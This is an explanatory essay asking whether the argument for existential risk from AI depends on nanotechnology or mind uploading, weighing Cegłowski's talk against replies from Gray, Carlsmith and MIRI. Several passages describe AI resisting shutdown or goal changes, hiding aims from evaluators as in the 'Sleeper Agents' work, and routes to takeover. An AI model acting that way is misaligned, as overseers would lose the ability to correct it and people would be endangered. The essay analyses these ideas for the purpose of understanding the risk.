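# Does the case for existential risk from AI depend on nanotechnology and mind uploading?

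## What is the objection, and where does it come from?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that highly capable AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known book-length argument that this risk is real in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014). He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The core case, which involves no particular future technology, is that highly capable AI with goals nobody intended could disempower or kill humanity.

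Some critics reject the case for existential risk from AI without disputing its main argument, because they think it comes with beliefs that no sensible person would hold: molecule-sized machines that can build anything, minds that run on computers, the end of death, and a colonised galaxy. Most of these ideas are associated with transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to push human life and ability past their biological limits. Whether the case for AI risk depends on any of them is a separate question.

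### Cegłowski's talk

The best-known statement of the objection is *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He published the text on his website, Idle Words. He was responding to the argument in Bostrom's book, which he thought needed an answer because Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many Silicon Valley investors found it persuasive.

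Cegłowski does not treat every fear of catastrophe as foolish. He opens with the physicists of 1945 who asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. He calls their worry legitimate, and adds that they could trust their reassuring calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. The runaway reaction he then turns to is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that happens because AI is improving AI. Bostrom's argument goes through, he says, if six premises hold:

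1. Thinking minds exist, so minds are possible in principle.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if extraordinarily complicated, arrangement of matter, and with enough knowledge we could reproduce its behaviour in electronics.
3. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers still have room to become smaller and faster, by several orders of magnitude.
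5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and could redesign itself without having to grow up and go to school again.
6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself, over and over.

This outline is fair, and Matthew Gray, who answered the talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, accepted it with minor corrections in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). But the six premises only lead to a superintelligence. To get to the disaster, Cegłowski needs another premise, which he doesn't number, that an AI's values would not resemble ours unless somebody took care to build them in. He illustrates this with a robot whose designers want it to be funny. They go home for the weekend, the robot spends two days improving itself, and on Monday it greets them with a joke so good that they die laughing, as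 does everyone else who talks to it. Being funny is the robot's only goal, so it doesn't care whether people live, though it bears them no ill will.

None of the six premises is about nanotechnology, immortality or space travel. The closest any comes to uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a functional copy of it on a computer, is the premise that electronics could reproduce what a brain does. That premise is about what physics allows, not whether anyone will manage it. When Cegłowski explains the premise about speed, he allows for either "an emulated human brain or a de novo piece of software". So a person could believe that brains obey ordinary physics, expect that nobody will ever scan one, and still accept all six premises.

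Cegłowski raises eleven objections to the substance of the argument. He says we cannot define intelligence, so we don't know that it is a quantity a machine could maximise. He argues that superior intelligence does not guarantee control, since Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and Australian soldiers with machine guns lost to the emus they had set out to massacre in the 1930s. He also says that complex minds are likely to have complex motives. Another objection is that the AI that worked in 2016 did so because engineers poured enormous amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, which left no obvious part for an AI to keep tweaking to make itself smarter. The objections vary a lot in quality, and the one about the AI of 2016 has held up worst since then. But a sceptic can press all eleven without having any opinion about nanotechnology, and Cegłowski never argues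 in the talk that nanotechnology or uploading is impossible.

Cegłowski discusses those technologies later, under the heading "Transhuman Voodoo", where he says that anyone persuaded by AI risk also has to adopt "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs". The first is that any superintelligence "worth its salt" could make tiny machines that do all sorts of things, and then nobody would lack for anything. This refers to molecular nanotechnology, the building of complex products, including copies of the builder, by placing atoms or molecules one by one. (Ordinary nanoscience, the study of very small structures, is not in dispute.) The next belief is uploading, since such machines could also scan a brain, and people who can move into a new body or a virtual world no longer have to die. A kind AI could even resurrect the dead, for example by using nanomachines to look through Cegłowski's memories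 of his father and build a simulation of him. The last is galactic expansion, though Cegłowski admits that he has "never understood precisely why" it belongs in the basket, only that transhumanists always put it there.

A little further on Cegłowski adds the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our own world is a computer simulation. Historians with vast computing power would simulate the past, he reasons, in enough detail that the people in the simulation were conscious. Those people would eventually invent computers and run simulations of their own. Simulated worlds would soon far outnumber the real one, and a simple count would then make it likely that we live in one of them. By this point he can list four separate routes to immortality:

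- medical nanomachines that keep the body young
- brain scans, including scans of the dead and the frozen
- reconstruction of a dead person from other people's memories, from records or from DNA
- an appeal to whoever runs our simulation to reload a backup

He takes the abundance as a sign that belief in superintelligence is really a religion.

Cegłowski treats nanotechnology as a consequence of superintelligence, not a premise. Several of his conclusions also require a superintelligence that is on our side. He specifies a "friendly" one when he says nobody will die, and a "kind" one when he describes raising the dead. People who worry about AI fear a different outcome, in which nobody lives forever.

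### Prerequisite, consequence, company

People who repeat the objection often conflate three claims, and evidence that would settle one may not help settle the others.

The first version of the objection claims that the add-on beliefs are a prerequisite, so the core case fails if molecular nanotechnology cannot exist. Part of Cegłowski's talk encourages this reading. To show how a takeover might go (that is, how AI systems might gain power that humans cannot take back), he quotes Bostrom's picture of nanofactories that spring up all over the globe at the same moment and produce nerve gas or mosquito-sized missiles. If an AI had no other way to win, proving that nanofactories cannot work would refute Bostrom. But Cegłowski has already mentioned more ordinary methods. The AI might persuade people to give it access to factories, synthesise DNA for it or simply connect it to the internet, where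 it could hack into whatever it liked.

"Transhuman Voodoo" states the version of the objection in which the add-on beliefs are a consequence of the case for existential risk. In this version, the case does not rest on nanotechnology, but anyone who accepts the case must also accept nanotechnology, and since nanotechnology is absurd, something must be wrong with the case. This argument is valid, because any claim that implies a falsehood is false. But the critic has to show both that the implication holds and that the implied belief is false, not just that it sounds weird.

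Whether nanotechnology is a prerequisite or a consequence of the core case affects what evidence proponents need. If it is a premise, they need independent grounds for believing in it, and any doubt about it weakens their conclusion. If it is something a superintelligence would probably invent, the grounds for expecting superintelligence are already grounds for expecting nanotechnology, so proponents need no separate proof. If a superintelligence were certain to invent it, rejecting nanotechnology would still mean rejecting the core case. But because the link is only probable, proponents can give up nanotechnology and keep most of their case.

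For example, an engineer in 1900 might have predicted that aeroplanes would become practical and, when friends pressed her, conceded that armies would then bomb cities from the air. A friend who found that idea preposterous would have had some reason to recheck her prediction about aeroplanes. But he would have been mistaken to say that her case for aeroplanes assumed the bombing of cities.

The remaining version of the objection is that the people who make the case for AI risk also believe in uploading and immortality, which is a reason to distrust their judgement whether or not the beliefs are logically connected. Cegłowski openly argues this way. He distinguishes the inside view, judging a claim by its content, from the outside view, judging it by the class of claims or believers it resembles. He gives the example of visitors in funny robes who come to the door with an ironclad argument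 that a UFO is on its way to collect humanity. A person might lose the debate with them point by point and still be right to conclude that they belong to a cult.

"Transhuman Voodoo" is in the half of the talk that Cegłowski calls "The Outside Argument", which he introduces by asking what kind of person these beliefs turn you into. He words the passage as a claim about what would follow from true artificial intelligence, but uses it to warn listeners about the people who believe in it. His closing remark, that there is "a lot of weird ancillary stuff packed into this assumption" of true artificial intelligence, could also be read as a claim about what the assumption requires. Nobody should expect a funny talk to keep these claims separate, but a listener who is convinced of one can easily come away believing another. Cegłowski can point to Ray Kurzweil, the futurist then working at Google,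 who believes that he will never die, but Kurzweil's belief is no reason to think that Bostrom's argument needs immortality.

Cegłowski's talk makes another charge that often accompanies these, that anyone who trusts the absurd results of "a long chain of abstract reasoning" should not be in charge of a culture. He compares AI risk to string theory, which is fun to think about but completely out of reach of experiment. Strictly, this is a complaint about who has influence, but many readers will also see a point about probability in it, and that point is reasonable. When an argument has many steps and each may fail, the conclusion is less certain than any single step, and without experiments it is hard to find out which step has failed. Nanotechnology and uploading make this problem worse if they are prerequisites for the danger, because each adds a step that may fail. If they are only further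 things that a superintelligence might do once it exists, they add no steps to the argument for the danger.

### The objection since 2016

The talk spread within weeks. In December 2016 a science fiction writer praised it on the blog Boing Boing as an expert puncturing of "AI Alarmism", and a MetaFilter post titled *Roko's Basilisk* (2016) shared it with that site's members. Gray replied for MIRI the following January that beliefs which cluster together are still distinct. In May 2023 Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, shared the talk again with the comment "Still accurate".

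People are still sharing it. On 1 June 2026, a user called thoughtpeddler (2026) posted it to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The next day, a Boing Boing post, *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, recommended it and quoted the line about the long chain.

The comments under thoughtpeddler's post are a fair sample of how people use the objection now. One commenter went through the talk heading by heading and dismissed "Transhuman Voodoo" as an appeal to incredulity, an argument that the ideas sound too incredible to believe. Another recalled the scare over grey goo, a runaway mass of self-copying nanomachines that would eat the Earth, and said people took it seriously because the man who wrote the book about it was at MIT. This commenter thought that very clever people are the best at rationalising absurd ideas, and that the fear of a sudden leap to superintelligence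 is similarly silly.

This objection resembles the argument from company. It holds that because an earlier prediction from similar people looks foolish in hindsight, the new one is probably foolish too. But the same commenter also called AI very dangerous, and listed mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and home-made biological and chemical weapons among the reasons. So someone can reject all the transhumanist ideas and still worry a good deal about AI.

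Proponents have also given critics material for the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is probably the most prominent person to argue that AI will kill everyone, described one way it could happen in his post "AGI Ruin". According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay examining the idea, his AI invents nanomachinery that builds "diamondoid bacteria", which replicate on solar power. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound, meaning roughly the least that a superintelligence could do to us if it wanted to. But in an online exchange with him about nanotechnology, one participant reported seeing several social media posts by AI sceptics who cited Yudkowsky's leaps of faith on the subject as a key reason for rejecting the entire argument.

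That anecdote doesn't tell us how common such sceptics are, but the exchange shows why the misunderstanding, if it is one, is so easy to make. One participant had always assumed that "nanotech" was a placeholder for whatever powerful technology a superintelligence might invent, and asked how anyone could be confident that nanotech itself was physically possible. Yudkowsky replied that we basically know it can be done, and did not say that the word was a placeholder.

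## What does the case for existential risk from AI assume?

The case for existential risk from AI depends on nanotechnology or uploading only if one of them is a premise, or if some premise is unbelievable without it. Three statements of the core case are explicit enough to check. Matthew Gray ended his 2017 reply for MIRI with a list of the beliefs his own view depends on. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out an argument in six premises and gives a probability for each. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI as an extinction threat, makes five main claims.

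### The premises

Gray told Cegłowski that he would be "much more sympathetic" to the sceptical arguments if he stopped believing any one of these propositions:

1. An agent can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power.
3. More computational ability can help an AI improve itself, and the improvements can feed on each other, with each doubling taking more like weeks than years.
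4. People have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents that more or less maximise an assigned objective.
5. Human empathy, moral reasoning and restraint rely partly on specialised features of our brains. A general problem-solver doesn't need those features, so it would be easier to build one without empathy than with it.

Gray says the list is incomplete, and it isn't an argument with a conclusion, but a sceptic can still dispute its propositions. The one about benevolence would be false if intelligence by itself made agents kind. The one about power would be false if the outcomes of conflicts depended mostly on things that thinking can't supply. Self-improvement would fall short of what Gray expects if each gain made the next one harder to find. The economic incentives would be weak if companies earned more from narrow tools than from autonomous agents. If being good at solving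 problems in general required empathy, we wouldn't have to build empathy in separately.

Neither nanotechnology nor mind uploading appears in the list. The proposition about empathy mentions human brains, but uploading would, if anything, reduce the worry about empathy, because a faithful copy of a human brain would retain that brain's empathy.

Carlsmith's argument is more complete. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world that is good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His premises all concern the period up to 2070, and he estimates the probability of each one on the assumption that the premises above it are true.

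| Premise | Probability | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress falls short for half a century |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan turn out to do the work well enough |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking works, or testing exposes the bad systems |
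| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People respond properly to earlier, smaller failures |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People contain it |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems go on to create a good future anyway |

Multiplied together, the probabilities come to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He never claimed much precision for these figures. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. (Whether multiplying premises like this is a good way to estimate a risk is a separate dispute.)

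None of the six premises mentions nanotechnology or mind uploading or requires either to be possible. Carlsmith does mention grey goo in a footnote, alongside pathogens and computer viruses, as an example of something harmful that copies itself. He contrasts it with the AI systems he worries about, which, unlike grey goo, have plans.

Carlsmith also leaves out two assumptions that many people think the case needs. His APS systems don't have to be superintelligent or match humans at everything, as long as they are better than the best humans at some tasks that matter for power. He also explicitly doesn't assume an intelligence explosion or any sudden jump in capability. Thinking that superintelligence is a fantasy therefore isn't by itself a reason to reject his argument, though it would presumably be harder for weaker systems to take over.

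MIRI claims much more in *The Problem*. It argues that AI capabilities won't stop at the human level, that artificial superintelligence is very likely to behave as if it has goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. It also argues that governments could still prevent the catastrophe if they acted aggressively enough, but this is a policy recommendation, and the argument for the danger doesn't depend on it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't act this way.

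Each of the other claims could fail too. AI might stall at about the level of the best human scientists. It might complete long and difficult projects without the stubborn pursuit of an objective that MIRI thinks such projects require. Developers might find training methods that reliably produce the goals they want. Or a superintelligence with the wrong goals might be unable to beat us, or have no reason to. MIRI discusses very small machines only in connection with lethal danger, as one way an AI might win, and doesn't mention uploading.

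### Goals that nobody intended

All three statements require a reason to think that a very capable AI might have goals that are bad for us. The reasoning usually starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI whose goal is to lose at chess. As it becomes more intelligent, it will get better at losing. It won't conclude that trying to win is objectively right or switch to relieving poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "good".

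The orthogonality thesis is a claim only about what is possible, which makes it hard to refute but limits what it can prove. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and decent goals might still go together in the systems people actually build. So the core case also needs a reason to expect that developers will fail to give their systems the goals they intend.

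MIRI's reason is that developers train a modern AI by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well, without writing down its goals. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes but produced animals that like sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI might learn a substitute for the intended goal that produces good behaviour in training but not later.

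The worry is about a gap between an AI's behaviour and its goals. People who accept that this gap exists still disagree a lot about how wide it is. MIRI thinks the odds of getting a superintelligence's goals right in the next decade are extraordinarily low. Carlsmith gave only a 40% probability to the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, partly because he found it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking "goes a long way".

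Cegłowski rejects the orthogonality thesis. In *Superintelligence* he suggests that having complex motives may be part of what it means to be intelligent. He is arguing against the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paper clips and turns everything into them, including people. He thinks such a machine would more likely spend its time writing poems about paper clips or arguing about them online.

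Gray replied that an agent may need a very complex understanding of the world to achieve a goal, but the goal itself can stay simple. A corporation that tries to maximise its net present value has one simple aim, but pursuing it takes an enormous amount of organisation and planning. If an agent ranks its plans by how many paperclips each will produce, it will choose a paperclip factory over poetry, however eloquently someone argues for poetry.

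I think this shows that a brilliant agent with a simple goal is a coherent idea, but not that such agents are likely, and Cegłowski's claim was about likelihood. He could be right about that without weakening the core case, because complex motives don't have to be humane, as Gray pointed out in 2017. An AI with a hundred odd motives and no concern for people would be about as dangerous as an AI with one. By 2025 MIRI itself expected something messier than a paperclip maximiser. It argues in *The Problem* that guessing an AI's ultimate objectives in advance is probably hopeless, just as nobody could have predicted that evolution would produce a species that enjoys slapstick comedy.

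The case also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for many different goals. Without it, an AI with odd goals might not be dangerous, since most of those goals might leave people alone. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which captures its opponent's pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates them. Similarly, a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation, because it can't achieve much once it is off. It also has a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, and to stop people from changing its goals.

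Cegłowski replies that intelligence doesn't guarantee ambition. His example is an old roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around all day playing *World of Warcraft*. Gray partly agrees. He says that humans aren't maximisers, so it may be possible to design AI systems that pursue limited tasks and stop. But he doubts that this will happen by default, because companies profit from systems that solve more problems more quickly, and an idle system would have no customers. The roommate example does show that instrumental convergence doesn't apply to every intelligent system. It applies to systems that pursue goals well beyond their immediate task, and the case for existential risk fails if developers can make useful systems that don't.

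Philosophers also debate how far the argument can rely on the convergence claim. Some researchers have tried to support the claim with mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad disputes what those theorems establish. This dispute is about how agents choose, and neither side's position depends on a view about nanomachines.

### Can AI improve itself?

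Two more of Cegłowski's objections are about self-improvement. The first is that the networks of 2016 were simple, data-hungry and opaque once trained, and that nobody could improve them "short of retraining on even more data". The second compares an AI to a surgeon. Cegłowski can't become the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived by repeatedly finding and operating on the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery, because brains are too interconnected. Artificial minds may be too.

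Gray replied briefly to the first of these. He said it might be true, but that we should prepare for smarter-than-human AI because it matters, whether or not it is close. He discussed the surgeon at more length, and argued that this is one of the obvious ways people and AI systems might differ. A person who discovers a better way to build neurons can't install them in her own head, but an AI that discovers a faster way to do the arithmetic inside a neural network can patch itself and restart, or copy its own code to build a "child".

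Gray's example is good, but it shows an improvement in speed, and Cegłowski was asking about ability. MIRI's later writing partly supports him on that point. A main theme of *The Problem* is that nobody understands what goes on inside trained networks. If engineers can't find the part of a network that is good at designing networks, an AI of similar ability may not find it either.

But an AI can speed up AI research without changing its own network. It can do what human engineers do, such as write better training code, design better chips or find better data, and then use the results to train a successor. This is retraining, which Cegłowski treated as the exception. Carlsmith defines an intelligence explosion broadly enough to include this, as explosive growth in the capabilities of the most advanced systems, driven by AI feedback loops, with no need for any single system to improve itself.

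Progress also doesn't always depend on collecting more human data. AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to far surpassing every human player in three days, with no access to human games or strategy. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to an AI researcher who had argued that no such explosion would happen. It argues that self-improvement is "only one input" into the question of how quickly capabilities can grow, because the fast progress in Go involved nothing like a self-improving AI.

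By 2025 the broader loop had begun, at least in a modest form. MIRI's *The Problem* notes that people already used AI to speed up software development, including AI research. This is evidence against the idea that AI built on neural networks cannot contribute to its own progress, but it isn't yet evidence for doubling times of weeks. The share of research that AI performs can rise a lot while the pace of that research rises only a little. If AI wrote all of a laboratory's code overnight, the researchers would still have to wait for the next training run to finish, and they would still have a limited number of computers to run it on. Carlsmith similarly argues that improving an AI can take computing power, data, and trial and error in the real world, and that anyone who assumes a feedback loop will explode instead of petering out needs to justify that assumption.

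Gray's claim about weeks is probably the most open to challenge of his five propositions. How much the core case would weaken without it depends on the version of the argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes an intelligence explosion as a separate step in its reconstruction of the standard argument. In that reconstruction, we fail to specify what we want, the AI adopts instrumental goals such as self-preservation, its capabilities rapidly surpass ours, and it successfully resists our attempts to correct it. None of these steps involves nanotechnology or uploading. This version loses a step if the explosion never comes. Carlsmith's version doesn't depend on an explosion, although he agrees that rapid progress would make things worse by leaving people less time to learn from early failures.

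### Which premises can anyone test?

Cegłowski also complained that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". This was fair in 2016, and Gray conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". The technology has since changed, and some of the premises are now at least partly testable.

The claim that human ability isn't a ceiling for AI has the best support. In Go, according to MIRI, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a sceptic can reasonably doubt that AI will progress the same way in science or politics. There is less evidence that systems become more goal-directed as they get better at long tasks, but MIRI reports that OpenAI's o1, which does more extended thinking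 and planning than its predecessors, also pursued its tasks more persistently.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the premises of Carlsmith's argument into smaller claims that are easier to check. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This matters because a system must be able to tell when it is being tested to behave well only during tests.

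Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an experiment close to this in its January 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents". Its researchers gave a model secret instructions during training and then evaluated it. According to MIRI, the model was able to keep the instructions secret and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie to its evaluators so that they would release it. The evaluation group Apollo Research reported similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024.

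These results are evidence that a model can hide an aim from the people testing it. But in Anthropic's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the model that aim. The core case depends on models acquiring bad aims even when everyone is trying to prevent it, and "Sleeper Agents" doesn't show how often that happens.

Carlsmith said in advance that "warning shots" would be stronger evidence. These are incidents in which early systems lie to people, break out of contained environments or get access to resources without permission. He thinks they should make us very worried. He also expects them to become rarer as systems become more capable, even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem, because a more strategic system can better predict which attempts people will catch.

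Sceptics can fairly object that if bad behaviour in weak systems confirms the theory, and good behaviour in strong systems doesn't count against it, it is hard to see what observation could reassure anyone. The answer has to be that evidence could also come from inside a model. If researchers could read off its objectives, they could tell a system that would keep behaving well from one that was waiting for a chance to misbehave. This would work in principle, but researchers weren't close to being able to do it in 2024, when Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

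No laboratory can safely reproduce a situation in which an AI has a genuine opportunity to take over. MIRI compares this to vetting a candidate for high office. If you gave someone power in a board game while they knew you were watching, you wouldn't learn much about how they would use real power. MIRI takes this as a reason not to build superintelligence, while Cegłowski would take it as a reason to distrust the whole theory. His complaint about experiments still applies to the end of the argument, though no longer to the beginning.

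### The premise about winning

The last step of the argument is also where nanotechnology can enter. Every version has to claim that a misaligned AI could defeat us. Gray's version requires computational ability to turn into power. Carlsmith's requires power-seeking to grow from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, into the permanent defeat of nearly everyone, which he thought somewhat less likely than not. MIRI's requires a superintelligence to outmatch us in the physical world as Stockfish outmatches a human at chess.

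None of these claims is about a particular weapon, but anyone judging whether they're true will ask how the AI would do it. Carlsmith's list of possible means is mostly mundane, and includes hacking, buying computers, and paying or persuading people to help. It also includes developing new technology, such as rapid and precise manufacturing and advanced weapons, though Carlsmith warns that this could take laboratories, workers and a lot of time.

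MIRI's case relies more on new technology. It says we should imagine AI as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do. Every experiment would seem painfully slow to them, so MIRI expects them to favour small-scale machinery or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments and build infrastructure much faster than anything human-sized. It adds that many plausible takeover scenarios involve self-replicating "biological agents or machines".

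The "or" matters because engineered microbes don't require building a machine atom by atom. If molecular nanotechnology turned out to be impossible, MIRI's argument would lose one of the AI's fastest routes to victory. Readers who had relied on that route should then think a takeover less likely, though how much less depends on how good the other routes are. Uploading has no such role, since neither Carlsmith's list of means nor MIRI's essay describes an AI winning by copying anyone's brain.

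## Does accepting the case commit anyone to nanotechnology and uploading?

Some critics of the case for AI risk argue that if AI could destroy us, then a superintelligence could build molecular nanotechnology. They consider molecular nanotechnology implausible, so they conclude that it is also implausible that AI could destroy us. The same argument can be made with uploading in place of nanotechnology.

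The argument is valid. People have long disputed, on technical grounds, whether molecular nanotechnology is implausible. But even if it is, the argument could still fail, because its first premise might be false.

### Does superintelligence imply nanotechnology?

More than a decade before Cegłowski's talk, Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the first superintelligence would probably be quick to develop any technology we can currently foresee. His main example was "mature molecular manufacturing", and he listed eight applications of it, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power, self-replicating space probes, an end to ageing and disease, uploading, and the revival of people whose bodies were frozen after death. These cover most of the beliefs in Cegłowski's basket, so he was describing a view that a leading proponent held.

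But Bostrom only said "likely", and a superintelligence can't build anything that physics forbids. So his claim is that if superintelligence arrives and molecular nanotechnology is physically possible, the superintelligence will probably work out how to build it. Someone who is sure that nanotechnology is physically impossible can accept this and still expect superintelligence, just as we can rule out perpetual motion machines without concluding anything about how intelligent a machine can be.

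Other critics think nanotechnology is possible in principle but hopelessly difficult. They are usually judging what human engineers can do. Someone can consistently believe that people won't manage it for centuries and that a mind far better than ours would manage it sooner, so the difficulty of nanotechnology isn't evidence that no such mind will exist.

Doubts about nanotechnology make a stronger objection when they rest on a broader doubt that intelligence can achieve much without factories, tools and years of trial and error. Cegłowski makes a similar point in *Superintelligence*, where he imagines Intel's best chip designers marooned on an island and says they would need centuries to get back to making microchips. If a superintelligence couldn't build nanomachines for that reason, it might also fail at other things it would need to do to defeat us, so a critic would be right to connect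 doubts about nanotechnology with doubts about the risk. But the objection would then be about the limits of intelligence, and if a critic can establish those limits, nanotechnology is only an example that could be left out.

The link to uploading is weaker. Bostrom and Cegłowski both say nanotechnology would make uploading possible, so uploading takes at least one more step than nanotechnology does. A superintelligence would also need a reason to scan people's brains, and an AI trying to remove humans as an obstacle wouldn't obviously have one.

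### What if nanotechnology is impossible?

We can make the argument more precise with probabilities. Let R be the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and let N be the claim that a superintelligence could build molecular nanotechnology. If R entails N, then N is true in every possible future in which R is true, so R can't be more probable than N:

P(R) ≤ P(N)

Someone who gives N a 5% chance could then give R at most 5%. If physicists proved N false, the probability of R would fall to zero.

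If R doesn't entail N, this limit disappears. The probability of R is then a weighted average of how likely the catastrophe is with nanotechnology and how likely it is without:

P(R) = P(R|N) × P(N) + P(R|not N) × P(not N)

P(R|N) means the probability of R given N. Suppose that P(N) is 0.05, P(R|N) is 0.4 and P(R|not N) is 0.1. (These figures, like those in the table below, are invented.) Then P(R) is 0.02 + 0.095, or 0.115. If a critic then shows that nanotechnology is impossible, P(R) falls by only 1.5 percentage points, to 0.10.

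| Outlook | P(N) | P(R given N) | P(R given not N) | P(R) | P(R) after learning that N is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts nanotechnology, thinks AI has other good routes | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.10 |
| Doubts nanotechnology, thinks the other routes are poor | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0295 | 0.01 |
| Doubts nanotechnology, thinks there is no other route | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Confident about nanotechnology, thinks AI has other good routes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

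Whatever the figures, learning that N is false can't lower P(R) by more than P(N). So a proof that nanotechnology is impossible would barely change the risk estimates of people who already think it very unlikely, because nanotechnology contributed little to those estimates. Someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks we basically know that nanotechnology can be done, might have to lower his estimate much more.

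P(R|not N), which is how dangerous AI would be without nanotechnology, therefore matters most to a sceptic about nanotechnology. It also depends on why N is false. If chemistry rules out molecular machines, an AI could still hack, persuade and design viruses just as well. If N is false because intelligence is much less useful than proponents think, P(R|not N) should be a lot lower, and the second row of the table is probably closer to the truth than the first.

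### MIRI's two answers

Matthew Gray gave two answers to "Transhuman Voodoo" in his reply for MIRI. The first is that beliefs often cluster because similar principles lie behind them, but they are still separate. A person can think it important to give AI the right goals while also thinking that molecular nanotechnology is unfeasible, or that expanding across the galaxy would mostly be "an unprofitable waste".

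The invented figures in the first row of the table show how one belief can make another more likely without committing anyone to it. If we learned that R was true, the probability of N would rise from 5% to about 17%, because AI is more likely to destroy us in futures where it has powerful tools. Someone who becomes convinced of the danger should therefore take nanotechnology more seriously, but still think it is probably impossible.

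Gray concedes more in his second answer. He says we should expect AI to have a major effect on any technology held back mainly by a shortage of thinking. Someone writing at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have had to make at least a few extreme-sounding predictions to get the future right. Gray says we can debate whether AI will be that important, but if it will be, it would be odd for it to have no extreme consequences.

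These answers seem to pull in opposite directions. The first tells sceptics that they can leave the strange beliefs alone, and the second tells them to expect strange things. But they are compatible, because it is much easier to reject each extreme prediction than to reject all of them together. Imagine ten unrelated technologies, each with a 20% chance of being something a superintelligence could build. It would be reasonable to bet against any one of them, but the chance that at least one is possible is about 89%. (The real technologies aren't unrelated. If most of them need molecular manufacturing, they could all fail together.)

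So Gray's position does commit anyone who expects superintelligence to expecting that the world afterwards will contain things that would astonish us. Someone who doesn't expect this has probably not thought about what superintelligence means. A critic who is confident that no technology will ever be that disruptive can use this as a reason to doubt superintelligence. But that confidence is hard to justify, and Cegłowski himself gives a good example of why.

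Near the end of his talk *Superintelligence*, Cegłowski imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to a great alchemist such as Isaac Newton. The alchemist would learn that we can turn other metals into gold, but that the gold is radioactive and nobody is very excited about it, and that two handfuls of a metal that had never existed on Earth can blow up a city. Cegłowski says the truth about matter would have sounded to the alchemists like "pure mysticism", and he thinks we are in a similar position with the mind.

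Cegłowski uses the story to argue that we don't yet understand minds well enough to make predictions about superintelligence. But if true accounts of the future can sound like mysticism, then sounding mystical isn't much evidence against nanotechnology. The story also gives proponents some reason for caution, because the alchemists were right that something astonishing was possible but wrong about which astonishing thing would matter. A list of eight technologies drawn up before superintelligence exists might be wrong in the same way.

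The second answer is also limited to cases where thinking is the main obstacle, which proponents can easily forget. If nanotechnological machines would fall apart, or if each design needs years of experiments, then the importance of AI in general is no reason to expect nanotechnology in particular.

### Immortality needs a friendly AI

The argument so far has considered only what a superintelligence *could* do, but some of the add-on beliefs also depend on its being friendly. Cegłowski's wording allows for this in the case of immortality and resurrection. He says a society without scarcity would follow from any competent superintelligence, but that also depends on friendliness, because a paperclip maximiser with nanomachines would use them to make paper clips.

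In his earlier paper, Bostrom attributed the benefits he listed, such as an indefinite lifespan, to a superintelligence that cares about people, and the risks to one that doesn't or that cares only about the small group who built it. He also worried about a false utopia that we might welcome at first, but in which we would have permanently lost something essential to human life.

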